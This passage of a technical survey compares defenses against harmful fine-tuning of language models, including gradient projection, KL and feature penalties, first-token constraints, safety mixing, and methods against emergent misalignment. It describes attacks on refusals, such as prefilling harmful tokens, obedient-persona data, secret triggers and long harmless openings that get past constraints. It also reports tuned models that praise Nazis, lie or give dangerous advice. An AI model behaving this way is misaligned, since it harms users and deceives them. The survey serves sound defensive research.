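Projection depends on an accurate estimate of the safety gradient. In the two-weight example, suppose the true safety gradient is $(0, 1)$, but the few safety examples in the batch give an estimate of $(1, 1)$. Its dot product with the task gradient $(3, -1)$ is 2, so the training code detects no conflict and takes the full task step, which increases the safety loss. If the estimate is instead $(-1, 1)$, the dot product is $-4$ and projection gives $(1, 1)$, which is safe but reduces the task loss by only $2\eta$, compared with $9\eta$ for an accurate estimate. Larger safety batches make both errors less likely but require more computation at every step.

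The guarantee also holds only for small steps. Suppose the current weights are $(0, 0)$ and the safety loss near them is $w_2 + w_1^2/2$. Its gradient there is $(0, 1)$, as in the example, so projection leaves only the change in $w_1$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the projected step raises the safety loss by 0.00045, while the original step would raise it by about 0.01. With a learning rate of 1, the projected step raises it by 4.5 and the original step by 5.5, so projection hardly helps.

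Real learning rates are tiny, but a job may have thousands of steps. Zhang and colleagues show that the possible rise in each step is proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the possible rise per step to a quarter. The customer may then need twice as many steps, in which case the possible total rise is halved. Hu and colleagues reach a similar limit for GradShield, which uses the product of task and safety gradients to choose which customer examples to remove. The error in their approximation grows with the number of steps and the square of the learning rate.

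The optimizer can also undo the projection. SafeGrad and SPF were both tested with AdamW, which carries over part of earlier gradients and rescales each weight's update separately. If the safety gradient is $(1, 1)$, a projected gradient of $(2, -2)$ doesn't change the safety loss to first order. But if the optimizer halves the first component, the step becomes $(1, -2)$, which raises the safety loss. GradShield's formula accounts for this by using the optimizer's version of the task gradient. A provider that uses projection could apply it to the final update instead of the raw gradient.

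Even a perfect safety gradient reflects only the safety data. The projection can't correct a step that makes the model more willing to fulfill some kind of request if that change has little effect on the loss for the safety examples. Zhang and colleagues found that a safety example from one category of harm gave very good protection in that category but didn't always protect the others, although general examples worked across all of them. The problem with generic refusals and multiple-choice questions could also occur here, because a gradient from plain requests may not involve the weights that control refusals in the customer's format.

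Projection can also be too strict for legitimate customers. In joint training, a company that wants realistic phishing emails for staff training can outweigh a dozen refusals with 5,000 examples. With projection, adding examples doesn't help in the same way, because the training code removes the conflicting part of each batch's update. This is useful against an attacker, but the company may pay for a long job and get a model that has learned to write only the harmless parts of the emails, unless the provider leaves out the relevant refusals.

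### All three methods on one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared joint training, Lisa and SPF on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after five epochs. The first four result columns are for GSM8K combined with their harmful examples. The last is for harmless database code and is the most relevant to honest customers.

| Method | Harmful compliance | Math accuracy | GPU hours | Safety examples | Harmful compliance, code only |
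|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 97.4% | 84.9% | 1.26 | 0 | 28.5% |
| Joint training | 29.4% | 82.7% | 1.66 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Lisa | 12.6% | 83.2% | 1.52 | 500 | 14.8% |
| SPF | 0.0% | 84.7% | 1.61 | 1 | 0.0% |

All three methods use similar resources here, so the choice depends mainly on safety and task performance. SPF was best on both. Since it adds no training on refusals, its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning must come from the projection. This result is better evidence for projection than the SafeGrad comparison, where the safety data also had a larger weight.

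Still, the researchers were testing their own method against baselines they had set up themselves, and the result for joint training depends heavily on the safety data and its weight. Eiras and colleagues got harmful compliance close to zero by rewriting the safety examples in the customer's format, without changing the training algorithm. A provider that already mixes in safety data would probably do better to improve the examples first and then test whether projection adds anything. This is easy to test with SafeGrad, because without the projection step it is joint training with the same data, loss and weight.

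## Penalizing distance from the original model

A provider can also protect refusals without adding any examples. The original model already refuses harmful requests, so the provider can add a term to the loss that grows as the tuned model becomes less like the original. This term can measure the difference in the models' output probabilities, internal activations or weights.

### Distance in output probabilities

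The usual choice is a KL penalty. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write the loss as

$$L(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original weights and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. To compute it, the training code has to run every batch through both models, though with LoRA it doesn't need a second copy of the weights.

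Suppose the original model refuses a phishing request with probability 0.95 and the tuned model with probability 0.5. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, the divergence of the tuned model from the original is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.95} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.05} \approx -0.32 + 1.15 = 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of divergence for natural logarithms.) The positive part comes from compliance, which the original model rarely chose and the tuned model chooses half the time. The divergence depends on which model comes first:

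| Tuned model's probability of refusing | KL(tuned ‖ original) | KL(original ‖ tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

The penalty is tiny for small changes and grows quickly for large ones. Harmful fine-tuning can cause large changes. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) estimated the probability that a model's answer begins with one of 22 refusal openings. Across five models, this probability was 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and 0.03 to 0.07 afterward.

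### Distance in activations and weights

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. A method called LDIFS penalizes changes in them:

$$L(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \lambda \lVert x_\theta - x_{\theta_0}\rVert^2$$

The vector $x_\theta$ concatenates the activations from selected layers at every token position. The training code has to run the original model on each batch and keep its activations in memory, so Kaczér and colleagues used only every fifth layer. The method comes from *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), which tested it on image models.

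LDIFS had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. When a Qwen model was trained on harmful medical advice, 19.8 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned without the penalty and 20.2 percent with it. The penalty didn't noticeably hinder learning either, so at the strength tested it may have constrained the model very little. *RefusalGuard* instead protects only the activations that carry refusals.

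An L2 penalty measures distance in the weights:

$$L(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

A provider that trains all the weights has to store the original ones as well. With LoRA, the distance is just the size of the added product $BA$. (Lisa's proximal term is an L2 penalty too, but it measures distance from a recent copy of the weights.)

An L2 penalty treats every weight as equally important. In the two-weight example used for gradient projection, only the second weight affected refusals, but an L2 penalty would make it just as costly to change the first. Elastic weight consolidation, which *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts to customer fine-tuning, multiplies each squared change by an importance $F_i$:

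$$L(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

A weight's importance is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the safety answers with respect to that weight. In the example, the importances would be 0 and 1, so the first weight could change without penalty. The provider needs safety data to calculate the importances and must store one per weight, but it can reuse them for every job.

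Safe LoRA changes the weights after training instead of adding a penalty. For each layer, *Safe LoRA* (2024) subtracts the weights of the base model, from before instruction and safety training, from those of the aligned model. If $V$ is the difference and $\Delta W$ is the change from the customer's job, the method computes

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{new}} = C\,\Delta W$$

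Here $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. Multiplying by $C$ favors the directions in which the original alignment training changed the weights most. To preserve task performance, the method replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$ only in layers where the similarity between the two is below a threshold. The provider needs the base weights but no safety data or further training.

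*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Safe LoRA hardly helped a Llama-3.2-1B model trained entirely on harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers to 96.1 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 96.7 percent without a defense. The researchers attribute this to how little the harmful training had changed the weights. If they are right, distance in the weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed.

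### Which prompts the penalty covers

Kaczér and colleagues compute the KL penalty on the customer's own data. Suppose a furniture shop's batch has three harmless requests, the divergence on each is 0.1 nats, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The penalty is 0.01. If the tuned model's probability of refusing a phishing request has fallen from 0.95 to 0.5, the penalty is still 0.01, because the batch contains no phishing request. Adding one would raise the average divergence to 0.28 nats and the penalty to 0.028.

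A penalty on customer data may still help indirectly, since the same weights produce both kinds of answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for this relationship, so the divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or about 27 percent of the variation, and noted that the earlier evidence came mostly from synthetic tasks. Drift on customer data is therefore a useful warning sign, but a provider still has to test refusals separately.

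It is more direct to compute the penalty on the provider's own harmful requests, as *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* does. If $p_x$ is the original model's distribution of answers to request $x$ and $p'_x$ is the tuned model's, one version of this loss is

$$L_c(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{safety}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, p'_x)\right]$$

On average, this has the same effect as safety mixing with self-generated answers. But cross-entropy uses only the tokens in each sampled answer, while the KL loss uses the original model's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Each example therefore provides more information, which may be why the KL loss needed far fewer safety examples than cross-entropy.

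The KL loss also preserves the original model's mistakes. If the original fulfills some harmful request half the time, the penalty discourages the tuned model from refusing it more often. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) avoids this by training a separate teacher model to refuse harmful requests and then using the teacher's probabilities as targets.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a way to protect refusals by limiting how much a small part of each answer can change. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argued that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. When the researchers started the answers of the base version of Llama-2, which has no safety training, with "I apologize,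 but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent.

Conversely, starting the aligned model's answers with five tokens of a harmful response made it give harmful answers 42.1 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the probabilities of the first tokens most, and six gradient steps raised the harmful compliance rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

Harmless data also produced unusually large gradients at the first tokens. The aligned model was likely to begin with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the customer's answers went straight to the point. After 10 steps of training on dialogue summaries, the harmful compliance rate was already 22.1 percent, and several hundred more steps raised it by only a few points. The researchers suspect that the large early updates disrupted refusals by accident.

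They therefore designed a loss that limits how much the probabilities of these tokens can change. Let $\rho_t$ be the tuned model's probability for the customer's $t$-th target token divided by the original model's probability for it. The loss is

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma(\beta_t \log \rho_t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Its gradient is the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by

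$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so $\rho_t = 1$ and $w_t = 1$. Once the tuned model makes a token ten times as likely as the original did, $w_t$ falls to 0.02 if $\beta_t = 2$, but only to 0.89 if $\beta_t = 0.1$. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The provider has to store only one probability per target token and can compute it before training.

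The loss provides no protection at the very start, when every $w_t$ is 1, so the researchers also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate over the first 10 steps. The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful compliance rates with each change alone and with both. The last column uses $\beta_t = 2$ for every token.

| Customer data | Ordinary training | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both | Strong constraint on all tokens |
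|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Math problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The constraint made a large difference against the two attacks. On the harmless datasets, the warm-up alone did nearly as well as the full method and left task scores unchanged, while the full method lowered math accuracy from 41.7 to 37.4 percent. A provider that is mainly worried about honest customers should therefore try a warm-up first, since it has almost no drawbacks.

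Later tests of the constraint gave conflicting results. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained five newer models on harmful data. Ordinary training raised harmful compliance to about 97 percent, while the constrained loss kept it between 4 and 14 percent. But in the all-harmful test by Peng and colleagues, the model trained with the constraint still gave harmful answers 48.5 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues used a much smaller model and the published code's settings, which may not suit that model. They also found that an attacker can get past a constraint on five tokens by putting a longer harmless opening before the harmful text.

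Training also affects how much a model's safety depends on the first few tokens of its response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the safety training and nearly tripled the suppression of harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still internally represent a response as harmful when they are far into writing it. A provider should check where its own model's refusals can fail before deciding which tokens to protect.

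### Varying the loss within a response

A harmful answer may begin harmlessly, turn dangerous in the middle and end with a warning. Peng and colleagues therefore choose between learning from the customer's text and staying close to the original model separately for each part of an answer. They use a guardrail model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and apply it to partial answers. After every $M$ words, it gives the probability $v$ that the answer so far is safe. The loss for each token in the latest chunk is

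$$v\, L_{\mathrm{CE}} + (1-v)\,\lambda\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The model learns mostly from the customer's text when $v = 0.95$, but most of the weight goes to the KL penalty when $v = 0.05$. The provider has to run the guardrail model many times for each example but can store the scores.

After training on entirely harmful data, the model gave harmful answers to 10.6 percent of AdvBench requests, close to the original model's 9.8 percent. Deleting the examples that the guardrail model flagged reduced the rate to 20.8 percent, so the guardrail model accounts for much of the benefit. The advantage of scoring partial answers was larger with a less accurate guardrail, which raised the rate of harmful answers by about 23 percentage points with deletion and 4 with the new loss.

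Peng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on harmfulness:

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\text{tuned}) \le \mathrm{Harm}(\text{original}) + \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}} + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence over whole answers and $\delta$ is the guardrail model's worst-case rate of missing harmful text. Even if $\delta$ is zero, a divergence of 0.83 nats allows an increase of 129 percentage points, which is uninformative because a rate can't rise by more than 100. Guaranteeing an increase of at most one point would require a divergence of at most 0.00005 nats. The guarantee also covers only the prompts on which the provider measures the divergence, so a low value on a furniture shop's data doesn't limit the increase on phishing requests.

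### When the customer wants a large change

The main objection to these penalties is that customers pay for fine-tuning because they want the model to change. Suppose the customer wants a single token that the original model rarely produces. If $q$ is the tuned model's probability for it, training minimizes $-\ln q$ plus $\lambda$ times the divergence of the tuned model from the original. Treating all other tokens as one outcome, the best values of $q$ are:

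| Original model's probability | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69% | 9% |

A weak penalty hardly matters if the original model sometimes gives the wanted answer anyway, but it matters much more if the customer wants something the original would almost never say. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, a KL penalty kept a model from learning arithmetic with swapped operators, though not from learning to answer questions in Faroese. The strong constraint on all tokens lowered Llama-2's math accuracy to 2.1 percent, from 25.5 percent before fine-tuning, so it damaged an ability the model already had as well as preventing it from learning.

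One reply is to restrict the penalty to tokens that matter for refusals. To find them, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compare an aligned model with its base version on harmful requests, average the difference in each token's probability, and keep the 50 tokens that the aligned model favors most. Making these tokens more likely in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B reduced its harmful compliance rate from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. Doing the same for random tokens had no such effect.

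The researchers then apply a KL penalty only to these tokens, with more weight on those that differ most. They compute it on the customer's data, where a harmful answer can skew even the original model's predictions of what comes next. To reduce this problem, they also calculate the original model's probabilities without the customer's prompt and combine the two sets. Across four models and up to 10 percent harmful data, the method kept harmful compliance between 5.75 and 9.27 percent on one test set and between 13.5 and 29.5 percent on another. Task accuracy was about the same as after ordinary training.

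The top ten tokens include "I", "can", "or" and a comma, which are also common in harmless answers. The penalty might therefore still affect a customer who wants the model to stop writing in the first person.

Goel and colleagues instead strengthen the penalty only when the training data looks risky. A simple classifier reads the original model's activations before it answers and produces a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1. The weight on the KL penalty is

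$$\beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,s$$

and the customer's loss gets the remaining weight, $1-\beta$. With $\beta_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\beta_{\max} = 0.9$, for example, a score of 0.05 puts 14 percent of the weight on the penalty, and a score of 0.95 puts 86 percent on it. In their harmful-data test, this kept harmful compliance between 1.7 and 9.1 percent, a little better than the constraint on the first tokens. It seems less suited to accidental damage, because a furniture shop's harmless data would get a low score and therefore only a weak penalty.

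### Combining penalties with safety mixing

A penalty on customer data doesn't require the provider to collect harmful requests, and it can preserve behavior for which nobody thought to write examples. Safety mixing directly trains the model how to answer harmful requests and can also correct the original model's mistakes. The two approaches can be combined, and Peng and colleagues offer some evidence on this. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on nine parts math problems, one part harmful examples and one part safety data. The other methods in the table appear to have used the same mix.

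| Method | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mixing alone | 10.5% | 26.1% | 35.0% |
| With Safe LoRA | 2.9% | 23.6% | 34.3% |
| With flagged examples deleted | 5.8% | 16.7% | 35.6% |
| With the first-token constraint | 22.5% | 55.5% | 8.0% |
| With the loss that varies within a response | 2.5% | 13.9% | 35.1% |

(HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments, or a later version of it.)

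Safe LoRA did little for the model trained only on harmful data, but here it improved on safety mixing with almost no loss of accuracy. The first-token constraint made both safety and accuracy worse, perhaps because it kept the model from learning from either the safety data or the customer's examples. The table covers one small model, and Peng and colleagues were testing their own method, so the exact ranking could easily change.

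Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained Llama-2 to recover from a bad start before running the customer's job with the first-token constraint. They used 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then switches to a refusal. Compared with the constraint alone, this lowered harmful compliance from 8.1 to 3.0 percent for the obedient persona. It made little difference for the 100 harmful examples or for an attack with a secret trigger, where the rate rose from 10.9 to 12.7 percent. Li and colleagues list combining defenses from different stages of fine-tuning as an open problem.

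A provider can also use a different loss for each type of example. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains a model to refuse harmful political requests more often, with cross-entropy on those requests and a KL penalty on harmless ones. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) also uses a KL loss on harmless data, with separate constraints on answers to unsafe prompts and on refusals of safe ones. In both cases, the KL loss discourages changes to answers that are already good.

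In a customer's job, the provider could use cross-entropy where it wants the model to change, on the customer's examples and on corrected refusals. It could use a KL loss on harmful requests that the original model already refuses and on harmless look-alikes that it already answers well. A customer could then teach the model swapped arithmetic operators without a direct penalty for the new answers, although the weights would still have to produce both those answers and the old refusals.

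## Preventing broad misbehavior after narrow training

Some customer data changes how a model answers harmless questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that worked but contained security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, for example because they praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Refusals are of limited use against it, because the user's question is harmless and should get a good answer.

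### Why insecure code affects other answers

In Betley and colleagues' dataset, users ask for ordinary help with Python and get answers that contain vulnerabilities, without any warning. Dubiński and colleagues recount how two control datasets help isolate the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the answers in the original dataset are hard to explain without malicious intent, while a teacher's request gives an innocent reason for them.

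Training could in principle teach a model to write insecure code without changing its other behavior. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models can learn such a narrow solution, but that the general solution, in which they misbehave broadly, is more stable and efficient. Experts the researchers surveyed beforehand did not predict that narrow training would cause broad misbehavior.

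The size of the effect varies widely. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o experiment with the same data and settings and got about 6 percent misaligned answers, though they used a single training run and only 30 answers per question.

Their project also shows why screening uploads isn't enough. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their dataset of dangerous medical advice but accepted the insecure code. The medical answers were absurd (one recommended daily alcohol in reply to a question about a heart condition), while the flaws in the code were obvious mainly to a software engineer. A screen for violence or hate would miss a security flaw in a working database query. A careless customer could easily upload years of its own code without knowing it was insecure.

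### Five defenses on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues compared defenses that a provider could build into its training service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,400 examples from each of four datasets: the insecure code and three sets of subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. They asked it Betley and colleagues' eight questions in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

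Two of the defenses were the KL penalty and the penalty on activation distance. A third, persona-vector steering, works in a roundabout way. The researchers have the model answer the same questions under a system prompt that asks for evil answers and under one that asks for helpful ones. The average difference between the activations at layer $l$ is a vector $e^l$, and during the customer's job the training code adds a multiple of it to that layer:

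$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + \alpha\, e^l$$

The provider adds the vector only during training. It pushes the model toward bad answers, so training on the customer's examples changes the weights less in that direction.

Inoculation prompting tries to prevent broad misbehavior by replacing the usual system prompt during training with one that tells the model it is an evil, malicious assistant. This prompt already makes bad answers more likely, so the weights need to change less to produce them. The provider leaves the prompt out when people use the model.

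The fifth defense is safety mixing, which Kaczér and colleagues call interleaving. They took ordinary requests with good answers from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, and added enough to equal 5 percent of the customer's examples. The table also includes a version with selected examples.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, customer's domain | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese questions |
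|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| No defense | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0% | 44.6% |
| Activation distance | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 39.2% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 43.0% |
| Random ordinary examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 40.9% |
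| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 38.5% | 40.3% |

(The first three result columns are averages over the four harmful datasets. The last two are accuracy on harmless tasks, with the hardest version of the arithmetic. Most of the results come from single runs.)

Kaczér and colleagues count a high number in the middle column as a success because they want a defense to stop bad medical advice from spreading to other subjects while still letting the customer teach it to the model. Few providers would want to sell that model, so the column is more useful as a check on whether a defense blocks learning in general. The KL penalty nearly halved the misaligned answers in the customer's domain, which fits its failure on the swapped arithmetic.

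A weaker KL penalty didn't solve this. On the legal data, a weight of 0.03 let the model learn most of the bad advice but left 18.4 percent of its general answers misaligned. A weight of 0.1 reduced that rate to about 3 percent, but it also reduced the rate of bad legal advice from 19.6 to 9.2 percent.

Persona-vector steering failed when the customer's job used reinforcement learning, although it looks like the best choice in the table. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on 100 test problems rose from 66 to 91 percent without a defense. It stayed at 66 percent with weak steering and fell to 38 percent at the strength used in the table. One likely reason is that the model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, and it writes worse ones with the vector added. Neither mixing nor the inoculation prompt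 hindered learning.

Most methods gave similar results on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Without a defense, 30.3 percent of its general answers were misaligned. The KL penalty reduced this to 2.8 percent and persona-vector steering to 0.6 percent. The inoculation prompt worked much better than on the small model, reducing the rate to 4.5 percent. Mixing worked less well, leaving 5.2 percent with random examples and 4.5 percent with selected ones. With four times as many added examples, those rates fell to 1.6 and 0.8 percent.

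### Choosing examples that misaligned models predict badly

Kaczér and colleagues select their ordinary examples by comparing an aligned model with deliberately misaligned ones. For each candidate $d$, they compute the average loss per token of its answer under the aligned model, $L_{\text{al}}(d)$, and under several misaligned models, whose mean is $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d)$. The score is the relative gap:

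$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{al}}(d)}{L_{\text{al}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

A high score means that the misaligned models assign the answer a much lower probability than the aligned model does. If training starts to misalign the customer's model in the same way, the loss on that example rises sharply and later steps counteract the change. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps examples with a very low aligned loss from dominating the ranking. When the researchers defended against one harmful dataset, they used misaligned models trained only on the others, since a provider won't have seen the customer's data in advance.

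Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the candidates are a helpful answer about repairing a bicycle and a refusal to write a phishing email:

| Answer | Aligned loss | Average misaligned loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67 |

The refusal scores six times as high. Misaligned models often fulfill harmful requests, so they give refusals a low probability. Refusals also tend to use stock phrases that the aligned model predicts easily, which makes the denominator small. Many of the top-ranked examples were therefore refusals.

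Kaczér and colleagues noticed that refusals in the mixed-in data led to more incoherent answers to general questions, so they dropped every example with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among the first ten words of the answer. On the 7B model, this lowered the incoherence rate from 17.0 to 13.4 percent and the misalignment rate from 2.3 to 1.0 percent. They don't explain the incoherence, but a plausible cause is that a model that has just trained on many refusals produces pieces of one even where a refusal makes no sense, such as in reply to someone who says they are bored.

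On the 32B model, leaving the refusals in made selection worse than random choice on three of the four datasets:

| Customer data | Random examples | Selected, refusals kept | Selected, refusals dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 3.2% | 13.8% | 4.0% |
| Medical advice | 11.3% | 16.7% | 7.9% |
| Security advice | 5.3% | 14.4% | 5.7% |

(Misaligned answers to general questions, with 5 percent added data.)

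With 20 percent added data, the version with refusals did about as well as random examples, so the disadvantage may be limited to small amounts. None of these runs used refusals alone, but the results suggest a risk for providers whose safety data consists entirely of refusals. Such data never shows the model a good answer to an ordinary question, and emergent misalignment damages those answers. Helpful answers to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, which providers need anyway to limit over-refusal, may also help prevent this damage. Good answers to a broader set of everyday questions would probably help more.

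The source of the answers also affects coherence. When Kaczér and colleagues raised the share of randomly chosen data from 5 to 20 percent on the 7B model, the incoherence rate rose from 18.5 to 29.6 percent. When they kept the requests random but had the original model write the answers, the rate at 20 percent was 14.5 percent. On the 32B model with 5 percent added data, the rate was 1.8 percent with the model's own answers and 7.4 percent with the public ones. This fits the earlier argument that a model's own answers disturb it less. The misalignment rates were about the same either way, so a provider might do best to have the original model write the answers and then apply the selection rule, though the study didn't test this combination.

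Selection also takes little compute. The researchers estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, while a hundred customer jobs take 80 GPU-hours.

### Blocking the features behind the misbehavior

A KL penalty discourages every kind of change in a model's answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize only a few internal features that appear to cause emergent misalignment. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activations down into tens of thousands of components, many of which have a recognizable meaning. The search has three steps:

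1. Compare the original model with a misaligned one on 44 prompts, and keep the features whose average activation changed most.
2. Strengthen each candidate in the original model to see whether it induces misbehavior, and reverse it in the misaligned model to see whether that repairs the damage.
3. Rank the features that pass both tests by how strongly they affect behavior before the answers become incoherent, and keep the top 20.

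Let $z_k$ be the activation of feature $k$ in the model during training and $z_k^0$ its activation in the original. If $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall, the loss is

$$L_c + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\right]$$

The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, so the customer's data can change everything else freely.

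Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice, after which 40 percent of its answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 percent with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty a hundred times as strong reduced it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of the answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty largely prevented this incoherence. The features they found with financial advice also worked for other data, such as bad health advice and vulnerable code. Averaged over six domains, the penalty removed 93 percent of the misalignment and lowered performance on the customer's task by about 4 percent. In their comparison, it gave a better balance than the KL penalty, persona-vector steering or inoculation prompting.

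These results are for one epoch. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, the misbehavior gradually came back, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's, token by token, eliminated the misaligned answers, so the cause must have been at that layer or earlier. They searched the layer again and found more features that could produce misbehavior, and penalizing both sets kept the rate lower. Longer training had apparently strengthened features that the first penalty didn't cover.

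The harmful-data experiments by Kaczér and colleagues also lasted only one epoch, so their mixing results may not hold for ten. Safety mixing lost most of its benefit in the 20-epoch math run by Zhang and colleagues. If customers can choose the number of epochs, the provider needs to test its defense on the longest job it allows.

### Why studies disagree about mixing

Not every study finds that mixing prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2026 workshop paper, used the 7B and 32B Qwen models to investigate why the results disagree. No single property of the added examples explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the test, because the standard questions are very short and lengthening them substantially changed the measured rates of misalignment on both models. A customer's chatbot may have a system prompt a page long, so a good score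 on a six-word question is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

The paper also identifies a region in the model's activations that predicts whether a set of added examples will work. Rewriting harmless examples to fall within this region substantially reduced misalignment at both sizes. Similarly, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a test question's distance from the harmful training data, measured in the original model's activations, predicts how much of the misbehavior will carry over to that question. Two test sets can therefore give different rates of misbehavior for the same model because one is closer to the customer's data.

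The standard test can also flag models trained on harmless data. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes Qwen3-4B models that scored as misaligned after training on several harmless datasets. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, training on correct answers to the coding tasks raised the misalignment rate from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. A provider that measures a rate of 1 percent after a customer's job should compare it with the rate after a harmless job and have someone read the flagged answers.

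### Misbehavior confined to the customer's subject

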